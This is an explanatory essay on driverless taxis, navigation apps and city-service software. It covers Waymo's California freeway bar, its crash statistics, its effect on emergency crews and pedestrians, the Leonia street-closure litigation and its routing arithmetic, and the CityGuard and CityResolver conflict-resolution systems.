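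On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. Normally the DMV must give a company 30 days' notice before restricting a permit, but its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets it act at once if the cars pose an "imminent hazard". The company may then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

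Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Its taxis still run on ordinary streets in California, as the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports.

The bar gave the DMV the decision about when the cars are ready, which Waymo had made for itself after the May pause. Waymo now has to convince the DMV that the cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. This is better for road crews, who are bystanders working around heavy equipment with little chance of getting out of the way.

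Waymo's software has handled several situations badly, including construction zones. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 cars after some drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Another recall covered more than 3,000 cars that might drive into standing water. Such recalls usually involve updating the whole fleet's software. This is an advantage over human drivers, who have to be corrected one at a time, but a fault can also spread to thousands of cars at once.

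### How Waymo arrives at 82 percent fewer injury crashes

Waymo usually defends itself by citing its safety record. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, *Fortune* reported in November 2026. It also claims a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes, according to Potter.

Waymo's researchers described the method in an earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles:

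1. They count every crash in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault.
2. They divide by the miles the cars drove without a human at the wheel.
3. They estimate a human rate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same cities, weighted toward the streets where Waymo drives most.
4. They raise the human rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police.

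If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 1,080 over 270 million miles. An 82 percent reduction would leave about 194.

The human crash rate is an estimate that includes an allowance for unreported crashes. If that allowance is too large, Waymo looks safer by comparison than it is. Waymo does the analysis itself, but companies must report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so outsiders can check the crash data. Errors of this kind could move the figure by several points but are unlikely to account for all of the 82 percent gap.

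About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles is too few to compare death rates reliably. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, in San Francisco, Dallas and Arizona, and says the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Experts cited in the article caution that the data so far come from limited operating conditions.

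The number of crashes can rise even as the crash rate falls. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, as it put more cars on the road. It had reported another 186 by early October 2026. More than 80 percent of those caused no apparent injury, and 82 happened while the Waymo was stationary. The rate is the relevant figure for someone choosing between a Waymo and a human driver. A resident who sees more of the cars each month may reasonably care about the total as well, although crashes overall should fall if the taxis replace human-driven trips.

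### Why the average does not settle who moves for a fire engine

Waymo's injury figures cover only crashes, so they would not include a patient whose condition worsened while a stopped car delayed the fire engine on its way to help.

Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department told ABC7 San Francisco that engines have ended up "nose to nose" with a Waymo that recognized the siren and stopped. Stopping is correct for a car at the side of the road, but in the middle of a narrow street it leaves the engine stuck. Crews can scan a code on the car to report it, but Elias said this works only some of the time. In July 2026 the department had 31 internal reports of such incidents. This figure is hard to compare with the 55 incidents of 2023 because the two counts may cover different kinds of events.

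In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across roughly a third of San Francisco, and Waymos stopped in intersections. The company said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, who fell behind because so many requests came in at once. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that over a thousand cars were stranded and 60 had to be moved by hand. One caller waited 53 minutes on the company's emergency hotline. According to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*, city officials got through only after the mayor called personally.

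San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told federal regulators that she was seeing "backsliding" on problems that had improved. In Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to the industry that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases" and gave companies until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) notes that NHTSA had been loosening other rules for driverless cars at the same time.

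Waymo's defenders can fairly reply that fewer crashes mean fewer injured people who need an ambulance. If the taxis in one city prevented 100 injury crashes a year and delayed 30 emergency crews by three minutes each, most people would keep the taxis. But a company can reduce the delays and keep its low crash rate by hiring more staff to move stalled cars, or by keeping its cars off streets too narrow for a fire engine to pass them. The average crash rate helps a regulator decide whether to allow driverless taxis at all, but it doesn't justify leaving the delays as they are.

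The gains and losses also fall on different people. A man having a heart attack at home does not benefit from a crash avoided across town, and he never agreed to let a taxi company use the street. His claim to those three minutes is stronger than that of a passenger who will be slightly late, and far stronger than the company's when the car is empty.

### Penalizing a car with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but found no driver to ticket. In California, a citation for a moving violation goes to a licensed driver and onto that person's record, while a parking ticket attaches to the vehicle. Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 per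 ticket. The pace rose from roughly 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026, which suggests that the fines were not deterring illegal parking, though Waymo's fleet was also growing.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) was meant to close the gap for moving violations. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to its manufacturer. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice where the car's registration papers are kept. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the company to forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must correct.

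The notice carries no fine. The trucking magazine Land Line reported critics' complaints that the act itself specified no consequences. The DMV has since said it may restrict or suspend the permit of a company that can't correct a fault or keeps repeating it.

| Offense | Human driver | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Parking illegally | Parking ticket | Parking ticket to the company |
| Illegal U-turn | Fine and a mark on the driving record | Notice to the manufacturer, no fine |
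| Blocking emergency crews | Fine, possibly jail | Notice if it broke a traffic law; local penalties from July 2028, for blockages of more than 30 minutes |

A notice has some advantages over a fine. A $200 fine is trivial for a company owned by Alphabet, whereas losing a permit could end its business in the state. A software fault also affects every car in the fleet, unlike one driver's bad habit, so the useful response is to find it and correct it everywhere. The weakness is the gap between a notice and a suspension. Until the DMV sees a pattern, each violation brings the company little more than paperwork. A fine that increased with each repeat violation would fill that gap, and a city could collect it.

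No police force appears to have publicly reported issuing a notice by early December 2026. Five months is a short time, and neither the law nor the rules require police to announce notices. The freeway bar shows that the DMV can act on serious incidents without waiting for notices to accumulate.

### Orders to clear the street

AB 1777 also sets rules for moving cars out of the way during an emergency. Companies must answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and each car needs a two-way voice link that reaches a remote operator within the same time. That operator must be able to immobilize the car, move it as an officer directs, or let the officer move it. Officials had previously described waits of up to three minutes, so a company that meets the standard would spare an engine crew most of that delay.

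Officials can also send a *geofencing message*, which marks out an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, though the cars may take longer to leave. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that a company may lose its permit if its cars violate such a zone. A geofence suits a burning building at a known address, but is less useful when a fire engine meets a taxi ten blocks from the fire. The crew would then have to use the phone or the voice link.

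Three days after these powers took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the July 4 fireworks. Despite a geofence planned in advance, driverless taxis stalled in traffic lanes, and some ran out of battery, so they could not have left even if ordered to. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of the taxis because of the same traffic jam. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, share live data with the city and prove in tests that their cars can handle large events.

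For Fleet Week in October, the city's transportation agency kept driverless taxis out of a large part of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for three days, but still allowed taxis with drivers. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that this was the city's first geofence for Fleet Week, though it had used them for other events, such as a music festival. AB 1777 defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected. A scheduled air show is neither, so the restriction probably depended on the companies' cooperation. No use of an emergency geofence under the law appears to have been publicly reported by early December.

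San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan wants to charge robotaxi companies for emergency responses that their cars obstruct. A bill in Congress, described in ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), would set national standards. California has gone furthest with Senate Bill 1246, signed in 2026, which will require companies to provide a technician who can come to the scene and establishes local penalties for blocking emergency crews. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* gives the threshold as 30 minutes. The penalty would cover a car abandoned after a power cut but not a taxi that holds up an ambulance for five minutes, even though a delay that long can be fatal.

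### The crossing game

Emergency crews want driverless cars to move, while pedestrians mostly want them to stop. Cars that reliably stop could change who has priority on the street. The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball made this argument in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do.

A pedestrian and a car reach a crossing at the same moment. Each can go first or give way. In the table, the first number is the pedestrian's result and the second is the result for the car's driver or operator. The numbers are illustrative. A short wait is a loss of 1, and a collision is a loss of 100 for the pedestrian and 20 for the driver or operator.

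| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, −1 | −100, −20 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

In the two stable outcomes, either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. Neither side would do better by changing its choice alone. Which outcome happens depends on what each predicts the other will do.

If being hit is 100 times as bad for a pedestrian as waiting, crossing is worthwhile only if the chance that the car keeps going is below 1 in 100. A human driver may be drunk, distracted or in a hurry, so a sensible pedestrian often waits even when she legally has the right of way. This is why drivers in Los Angeles kept the right of way in practice in 1925.

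If a driverless car always yields, *p* is zero and crossing is always the pedestrian's better choice. The car's operator can't bluff, because everybody knows how the software behaves. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could act with impunity around such cars, and that neighborhoods might become better places to walk. He also predicted that the cars would be slow on busy streets, which might deter customers.

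An operator that loses time at every corner has reasons to change the game, and each of the obvious ways works on a different number:

- **Fences** along the curb remove the choice to cross.
- **Fines** make crossing more expensive. If a fine hurts as much as 50 short waits and police catch one person in 40, it adds 1.25 to the cost of crossing, so waiting becomes the better choice.
- **A more assertive car** raises *p*. It doesn't have to hit anyone. It only has to make pedestrians think there is more than a 1 in 100 chance that it won't stop, for example by creeping forward while they hesitate.

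The model leaves out that most people don't walk into traffic just because they can, and that a pedestrian who steps out in front of a Waymo still has to worry about the human driver in the next lane. But Waymos are easy to recognize, so people could learn to cross in front of them and wait for human drivers.

Yielding also delays fewer passengers than it might seem, because the cars are often empty. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but carried passengers for only 32.3 million of them.

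### What the cars do around people on foot

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not support the assumption that driverless cars always yield. Kusano and colleagues found that Waymos had 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark for human drivers. This is strong evidence that Waymos are less likely to hit people, but weaker evidence that they yield, because a car can also avoid hitting pedestrians by driving past while they wait at the curb. At the end of 2024, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed Waymos repeatedly failing to stop for him as he waited at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco.

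The school bus recall is a clearer case. Under American traffic law, children at a stopped school bus with flashing lights have about the strongest priority of anyone on foot, yet some Waymos drove past such buses. The cause was a software fault, not a decision to take priority from children. But a parent at the bus stop would have been wrong to assume that *p* was zero.

A car programmed to yield may still be unable to stop in time. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the car had braked hard and greatly reduced its speed before the impact, and presented this as evidence of its safety. The car may well have done better than a human driver would have, but pedestrians still have to allow for braking distance, which software cannot eliminate.

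Millard-Ball's model does better at predicting what operators will want. In late 2025 Waymo told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had been making its cars "confidently assertive", because overly cautious ones got in the way of traffic in busy cities. The change applied to driving in general and may have helped other road users who would otherwise be stuck behind a hesitant taxi. But a company that makes its cars less likely to wait is doing what the model predicts, and pedestrians are among those who will have to wait instead. Injury statistics would not show whether cars are yielding to pedestrians less often, but a regulator could test for it by having people stand at a sample of crosswalks every few months and count how many driverless cars stop for them.

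There is less sign of fining pedestrians or fencing them off from the road. California stopped most jaywalking citations in 2023. After driverless taxis got stuck in crowds and traffic on the San Francisco waterfront on July 4, 2026, the city kept the taxis away from the crowd at its next big event rather than putting up barriers to keep people off the roadway.

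## Navigation apps that send traffic through residential streets

Navigation apps such as Waze and Google Maps influence where people drive by estimating how long each route to a destination will take and recommending a fast one. Each app acts as an agent for its user. Conventional routing software minimizes travel time and little else, according to *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026), so it does not account for the people who live along a shortcut.

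In Piscataway, New Jersey, officials say apps divert rush-hour drivers bound for Interstate 287 through a residential neighborhood to save a few minutes. The route may be the fastest one for every driver who takes it, but CBS News' *Piscataway, N.J. residents say traffic apps are disrupting their quiet neighborhood* describes lines of cars blocking driveways. One resident said her neighbor had waited more than 20 minutes to get out of her driveway.

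### Leonia closes its side streets

Leonia, New Jersey, has about 9,200 residents and is within two miles of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Its mayor, Judah Zeigler, told CBS News that 4,000 vehicles a day normally used Fort Lee Road to reach the bridge, but 12,000 did when there were problems on the bridge or the highways. On one such day in 2014, a school bus in Leonia hit and dragged a woman, who later died, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Jersey town closes streets to reduce traffic congestion due to apps*.

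In January 2018 the borough closed about 60 side streets to outsiders from 6 to 10 a.m. and 4 to 9 p.m. every day. Residents hung yellow tags in their cars, and people with a destination in town could still drive in. Anyone else risked a $200 fine. Waze changed its map to show the closures, VINnews reports.

The new map may have reduced traffic more than the police did. WABC reported that officers had begun writing tickets and that congestion had eased within weeks. But the borough's attorney later said that Leonia never enforced the ordinance, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*. If he was right, the signs and apps alone kept drivers out.

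The closures also kept customers away. In Fox 5 New York's *Leonia's nonresident vehicle ban hurts shops*, a florist said regulars from nearby towns had stopped coming because they feared a ticket. In neighboring Englewood, dozens of residents lined up at a council meeting to complain to Zeigler. He replied, according to Olohan's *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke*, that Fort Lee seemed happy with the closures and that two other towns had no issues with them.

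### Four years in court

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer from nearby Edgewater who drove through Leonia every working day, sued within weeks. According to Courthouse News, she argued that the ban violated her right to travel on public streets, pushed traffic onto other towns, and lacked the state approval that New Jersey requires for local rules affecting a state road.

The court decided the case solely on the argument about state approval. The state transportation department joined the suit, and on August 30, 2018, the trial court declared the closures void. Bariso (2018), in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, wrote that many of the closed streets met Grand Avenue, a state road, and that the state's transportation commissioner had never approved the closures. The judge also struck down the rest of the ordinance because it would cover too few streets to serve its purpose. CBS News reported that he ordered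 the borough to take down its signs and tell Waze and other apps that the streets were open.

Leonia passed revised ordinances in September. One covered about 32 streets and the other about 23, for the same nine hours a day. The borough also asked Bariso to suspend his ruling while it sought state approval. He refused in October, writing that Leonia was not "suffering" and that residents could leave for work or school a few minutes earlier. He thought a suspension would harm the many drivers passing through more than a refusal would harm residents. He counted the residents' time in traffic but not noise or the danger to pedestrians crossing the street.

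The commissioner rejected the revised ordinances without examining the evidence, relying on a 1955 opinion that towns could not create "no through" streets. In March 2020 an appeals court told her to review them properly, in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17*. She did, and rejected them again that October. The court upheld her decision on April 29, 2022, in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*. That appears to be the last ruling, and it leaves Leonia's streets open to everyone.

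The commissioner's second decision was better founded than her first. Leonia had relied heavily on a 1998 traffic study and had not supplied the engineer's certification that the law requires. The state's own traffic counts did not show that the rush-hour problem came from drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge. The counts do not rule out commuters from nearby towns who never used a highway, but they contradict the borough's main explanation. The legal test also shaped the outcome, because it is whether a local rule serves "safety and the expedition of traffic on the public highways" and gives no separate weight to residents' quiet or clean air.

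### The arithmetic of selfish routing

An app can serve each driver and still produce a bad result for everyone, as a simple example shows. One unit of traffic has to cross town. The main road always takes 1 unit of time, and the side street takes *x*, where *x* is the share of traffic using it. The side street is therefore fast when nearly empty and as slow as the main road when everyone uses it.

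1. Each driver compares *x* with 1. The side street is never slower, so everyone takes it. The total time is then 1 × 1 = 1. No driver can save time by switching alone, which makes this an *equilibrium*.
2. If a planner could assign the routes, the total would be (1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × *x*, or 1 − *x* + *x*². This is lowest when *x* is 1/2, where it equals 3/4.
3. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the selfish result divided by the lowest possible total. Here it is 1 ÷ 3/4, or 4/3.

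The example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In 2002 the computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio on any road network where travel times rise linearly with traffic.

The loss comes from an *externality*, harm that one person's decision imposes on someone who had no say in it. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) applies the idea to congestion. A driver who joins a busy road to save a minute or two delays each of the other drivers by only a few seconds, but those delays add up.

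So far the example includes only drivers. Suppose each unit of traffic on the side street also harms residents by 0.5, through noise, fumes and danger. The total becomes 1 − *x* + *x*² + 0.5*x*, which is lowest when *x* is 1/4.

| Share on the side street | Drivers' time | Harm to residents | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (selfish choice) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One half (best for drivers) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
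| One quarter (best for everyone) | 0.8125 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total under selfish routing is now 1.5, which is 1.6 times the lowest possible total. The app's recommendation has not changed, because none of its users bear the harm. Each driver still compares *x* with 1, so everyone would take the side street even if the harm were ten times as great.

An app that coordinated its users perfectly for their own benefit would not solve the residents' problem either. It would send half the traffic down the side street, twice the share that would be best if residents' interests were also counted. It would also have to keep half its users on the slower road, like the slow buses in the story of Amsterdam in 2040.

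Closing the side street doesn't slow drivers down in this example, because their selfish route choices had already made it as slow as the main road. Real main roads slow down as they fill. If this one took 1.2 when it carried everybody, closing the side street would add 0.2 to drivers' travel time and spare residents harm valued at 0.5. The closure would still be worthwhile, but that result depends on the value somebody has to choose for the harm.

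### Do apps really fill the side streets?

Some simulations show traffic shifting from freeways to local roads, as the example predicts. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) modeled Interstate 210 through Pasadena, California, and the large local roads on either side. As more drivers used routing apps, traffic left the freeway until all the routes took equally long, which happened when only about 17 percent of drivers used an app.

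Most of the evidence from actual streets comes from news reports. Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, screened 3,052 articles published between 2010 and 2023 and found 90 incidents, most of them in Britain and the United States. In 59 of these, navigation systems had moved traffic onto residential routes or shortcuts. Twenty-one involved heavy trucks on unsuitable roads, including one that got stuck on the railway tracks in an English village, and nine involved accidents. Because they searched for reports of harm, their study can't show how common such harm is or how many quiet streets lost traffic because of the apps.

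The largest recent study supports the opposite conclusion. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024; journal version July 2026), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome. They based the trips on GPS records from private cars and got routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following an app from zero to 100 percent in steps of 10 and ran the simulation ten times at each level. The remaining drivers took imperfect versions of the fastest route, as people without an app might.

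When everyone followed an app, the cars used between 4 and 14 percent fewer stretches of road than when nobody did. Traffic moved toward highways and other major roads. These make up about 6 percent of the network, but their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose sharply:

| City | Share of emissions on major roads, no app use | Share when everyone uses an app |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 17.6% | 36.3% |
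| Milan | 9.9% | 26.4% |
| Rome | 26.0% | 33.7% |

If real cities work this way, apps relieve many side streets and burden the people who live beside major roads. The apps' calculations leave out these residents, just as they leave out those on side streets.

However, the study doesn't rule out what Leonia described. It used routes requested for future dates, which were based on typical traffic rather than live conditions. It therefore missed days when an accident blocks a bridge and the apps reroute drivers around it, which is when Zeigler said traffic tripled. Waze offered no public access to its routes and was not in the study. Italian cities also bar traffic from some central streets, and the apps already respected those limits. Average traffic on a city's side streets can also fall even if it rises sharply on one shortcut.

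When cars line up for the Gotthard road tunnel, navigation systems divert them onto a road through six villages in the Swiss canton of Uri, where they hold up buses and emergency vehicles. Over 3,000 people signed a petition for protection, which reached the canton's government in February 2023. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) simulated the traffic, its emissions and the pollution reaching people's homes on a busy Saturday in July 2024 and a quiet Wednesday that November.

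On the busy day, traffic added the most pollution per resident in Wassen, where the motorway exit leads straight into the village. On the quiet day, the figure was highest in Schattdorf, at about twice Wassen's. Schattdorf's figure hardly changed between the two days because residents' own trips replaced the detour traffic. The model leaves out hills and, in its main results, wind. It also uses estimates for local traffic, so the order of the villages is more reliable than any exact pollution level. It doesn't isolate the apps' contribution, since some drivers would leave a jammed motorway without an app.

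### The case for the apps

Defenders of the apps can point out that these are public roads. Rosa had the same legal right to drive through Leonia as its residents, who drive through other towns themselves. A town that reserves its streets for residents while they continue to use other towns' streets is asking for special treatment.

That argument is sound, but it doesn't account for how apps changed the effects of open access. Shortcuts used to spread by word of mouth, according to a *Washington Post* article that Schade and colleagues cite, so only drivers who knew the area used them. An app shows them to everyone at once. A narrow street that can easily handle 50 outside drivers an hour may not be able to handle 500, even though each has a right to be there.

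The second defense is that spreading traffic over more roads helps the whole city. Google's own simulation, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), compared drivers' usual routes in Salt Lake City with routes from Google's live navigation. According to Cornacchia and colleagues, the app's routes cut travel time by 6.5 percent and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 percent on average. Residents may also benefit. In one run of the Swiss model, pollution near homes in Schattdorf fell when some cars switched to parallel streets.

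Whether apps spread traffic depends on how many people use them. In the Italian simulations, cars covered slightly more of the road network when few drivers followed an app, and clearly less when most did. Emissions in heavy traffic followed a similar pattern. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19 to 22 percent at full use. In Rome, the benefit peaked earlier, and Bing Maps ended up raising emissions by 9 percent. An app company can therefore point to emissions savings, but it can't assume they will grow as more people use its app.

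### Closing, slowing or charging for the street

Courts are more likely to uphold a street closure that applies to everyone than one that applies only to outsiders. In 2011 a New Jersey appeals court let Mahwah Township keep a 15-foot section of Olney Road closed. According to Archer's *Mahwah Twp. Wins Appellate Court Ruling in Road Safety Case* (2011), the suit came too late, and engineers' reports supported the closure on safety grounds. Leonia lacked that kind of support.

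The usual objection to keeping through traffic off a street is that the cars move to the next one. Gian-Luca Savino, one of Schade's colleagues, raises it in the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, and Piscataway's mayor has the same worry about banning left turns. This doesn't always happen. New York's transportation department says traffic did not increase on nearby streets during the five years that Brooklyn's Carroll Street Bridge was out of use, and the city decided to keep the bridge free of cars when it reopened in June 2026. However, Streetsblog NYC's *View From The Bridge* (2026) notes that the bridge had rarely carried more than a few hundred cars a day and that four others cross the same canal.

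*Traffic calming* changes the street so that people drive more slowly. Speed humps cut speeds by nearly 10 miles per hour, according to federal guidance cited in *Analyzing Residential Speeding Using Connected Vehicle Data* (2026). In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), the planning researcher Kelcie Ralph recommended that Leonia calm traffic with narrower streets, diverters and one-way rules, which would make the shortcut so slow that apps would stop recommending it. This approach needs no cooperation from the app company because the app already favors faster routes.

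Slowing traffic on the side street wastes time, though. In the worked example, humps that add 0.5 to the street's travel time reduce its share of traffic to one half. Drivers' total travel time stays at 1 because both roads now take equally long, and adding the harm to residents brings the overall total to 1.25. Slowing traffic is therefore worse than closing the street, unless slower cars also do much less harm to residents. Humps also delay ambulances and residents' own cars.

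A toll can produce the same split without wasting drivers' time. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) defines the right toll for drivers as the traffic on a road at the best split, multiplied by how much each extra unit of traffic slows that road. On the side street this is 1/2 × 1, or 1/2. To protect residents too, the toll must rise to 3/4, with 1/4 for delay to other drivers and 1/2 for harm to residents. A quarter of the traffic then uses the side street, where a driver's time and toll add up to 1, the same as on the main road. The total cost falls to 0.9375, which excludes the toll because someone receives the money, possibly the residents.

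*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) reports that reviews of road pricing find its benefits exceed its costs. But a charge that keeps poorer drivers off a street has little effect on rich ones. To collect the charge, a town would also have to identify every car on dozens of small streets, and Leonia could not get permission even for its signs.

### Changing what the app counts

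Data agreements are the mildest remedy aimed at the software. A city tells navigation companies about closures, truck limits and school zones, and the companies update their maps. Waze did this for Leonia, whose police chief called the company extremely cooperative. In France, the draft *Décret relatif à la numérisation des données et informations de circulation*, from the Ministère de l’aménagement du territoire et de la décentralisation, would require traffic authorities to make such information available in digital form. But these agreements only pass on rules that already exist. After the court struck down Leonia's closures, the same channel was used to put the streets back on the map. Piscataway had no closure to report, and its mayor says the state contacted companies like Waze without success.

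An app could instead include the harm to residents when it compares routes. In the worked example, a driver would then compare *x* + 0.5 with 1, and half the traffic would use the side street. That lowers the total from 1.5 to 1. To reach 0.9375, the app would also have to count the delay each driver causes others.

Several existing routing methods consider factors other than travel time. The method in *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* reduces the pollution that travelers breathe in New York, where one street can be twice as polluted as the next. This helps cyclists, but drivers who used it could bring their exhaust to the cleaner streets. *Popularity-based Alternative Routing* (2024) describes a method that steers cars away from popular roads to reduce congestion, though some of the less popular roads will be residential. TomTom's eco-routing,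 which weighs fuel against time, concentrated traffic about as much as the ordinary services did in the Italian simulations.

A navigation company that considered the effects on residents would offer its users slower trips, and they could switch to a competitor. Schade suggests telling drivers how a route affects the people living on it and letting the drivers decide. A truck driver might then accept ten more minutes in a jam to avoid a quiet neighborhood. Some drivers would do this, but each one who avoided the shortcut would make it faster for the rest.

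A law that binds every app removes that disadvantage. France forbids navigation services from encouraging mass use of secondary roads to relieve roads built for heavy traffic. Under a decree of August 2022, the local traffic authority may classify a road as secondary and ask the services to avoid sending large numbers of cars along it, according to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale. Climate Change Laws of the World's *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services* (2022) lists Google Maps and Waze among the services covered. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the effect on French side streets yet.

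The French rule limits only what apps recommend, so anyone can still choose to drive on the street. It also has a public authority decide which streets to protect, so the app company doesn't have to judge how much residents' sleep matters. Where an area has a mobility plan, the authority must classify roads within that plan, which could keep one town from shifting its traffic problem to the next.

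## Software that settles conflicts between city services

French authorities can classify a road months before an app sends anyone down it, but conflicts over a traffic light must be settled within seconds. For example, one program may request a long green light to clear an avenue while another needs the same light for an ambulance on the cross street. Researchers have been trying since 2016 to build software that settles these conflicts, in work that began at the University of Virginia.

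The researchers call each competing program a *service*, meaning an agent that reads sensors and controls city equipment to pursue one goal, such as short queues or clean air. It may act for a city department or a private company.

### How easily services get in each other's way

In *Detection of Runtime Conflicts among Services in Smart Cities*, Ma, Preum and colleagues (2016) used 61 days of sensor data from Aarhus, Denmark, to work out when eight imagined services would have acted. One service directed drivers to parking garages, and another kept cars away from polluted streets. These two would have issued contradictory orders 2,503 times, or about 41 times a day.

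The researchers also listed 41 services that a future city might run and drew combinations of them at random. For pairs, the chance of a clash was 31 percent over a shared device, 51 percent through effects on the environment and 78 percent through effects on people. Nobody had yet run such services together, so these figures reflect the researchers' judgment of how the services' goals would interact.

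Their category of effects on people included the case of a city that eases congestion by letting pollution rise in one district, harming residents with asthma. They also outlined a component that would learn preferences from both residents' feedback and city managers' decisions. Neither idea appears in CityGuard, the system the group built next.

### CityGuard: the highest priority wins

*CityGuard* (Ma, Preum and Stankovic, 2017) describes a watchdog program that sits between city services and the equipment they control. It intercepts every request, simulates the effects and rejects any that would break a city requirement on its own. It then checks the remaining requests for conflicts with each other.

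Some conflicts are obvious, such as one request to turn a light red and another to turn it green. Others arise only when separate effects add up. Suppose a traffic service diverts cars past a residential area near a chemical factory. Carbon monoxide from the cars or the factory alone may stay within the limit, but the combined level may exceed it. Someone who reviewed only one source would miss the problem, which is a good reason to have a watchdog that monitors both.

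CityGuard resolves conflicts by ranking services by category. The example order is safety, emergencies, the environment, then traffic, though a city could choose another. CityGuard grants the higher-ranked service's request and rejects the other. If both services are in the same category, it accepts whichever request performs better in simulation.

Researchers tested CityGuard, software that rejects unsafe requests from city services, with ten kinds of service at 20 places in a simulated lower Manhattan. One service closed streets around accidents. Emergency vehicles waited 19.3 seconds on average when that service ran without CityGuard, and 9.6 seconds when CityGuard rejected its unsafe requests.

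The test is less informative about pedestrians. The pedestrian service, which adjusts the lights when more than two people press the crossing button, counts as transportation, the lowest category. Without CityGuard, it raised vehicles' average wait from 122 seconds to 312. CityGuard reduced that to 131, presumably by refusing many of the pedestrian service's requests. The study's 11 measures of city performance cover vehicle queues, collisions, noise and three pollutants, but not how long pedestrians waited to cross.

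### CityResolver: a short list for a human

Ranking is crude because it can throw out a lower service's harmless requests along with the one that causes the trouble. Ma, Stankovic and Feng (2018), in *CityResolver*, replaced it with a procedure that compares combinations of requests:

1. The system intercepts the services' requests and detects a conflict.
2. An optimizer gives each requested action a weight and searches for combinations that have a high total weight and contain no contradictions.
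3. A traffic simulator starts from the current state of the city and plays each option forward, allowing for foreseeable events such as rush hour.
4. The program checks the predicted noise, pollution and waiting times against the city's requirements.
5. A dashboard displays how far each option breaks each requirement, and a human operator picks one. The city can also write a rule in advance that lets the program pick.

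The optimizer is needed because the number of combinations doubles with each added action. Eleven actions allow 2,048 combinations, and 100 allow more than anyone could simulate. In tests on over 500 conflicts with up to 100 actions each, the optimizer produced its options within a second.

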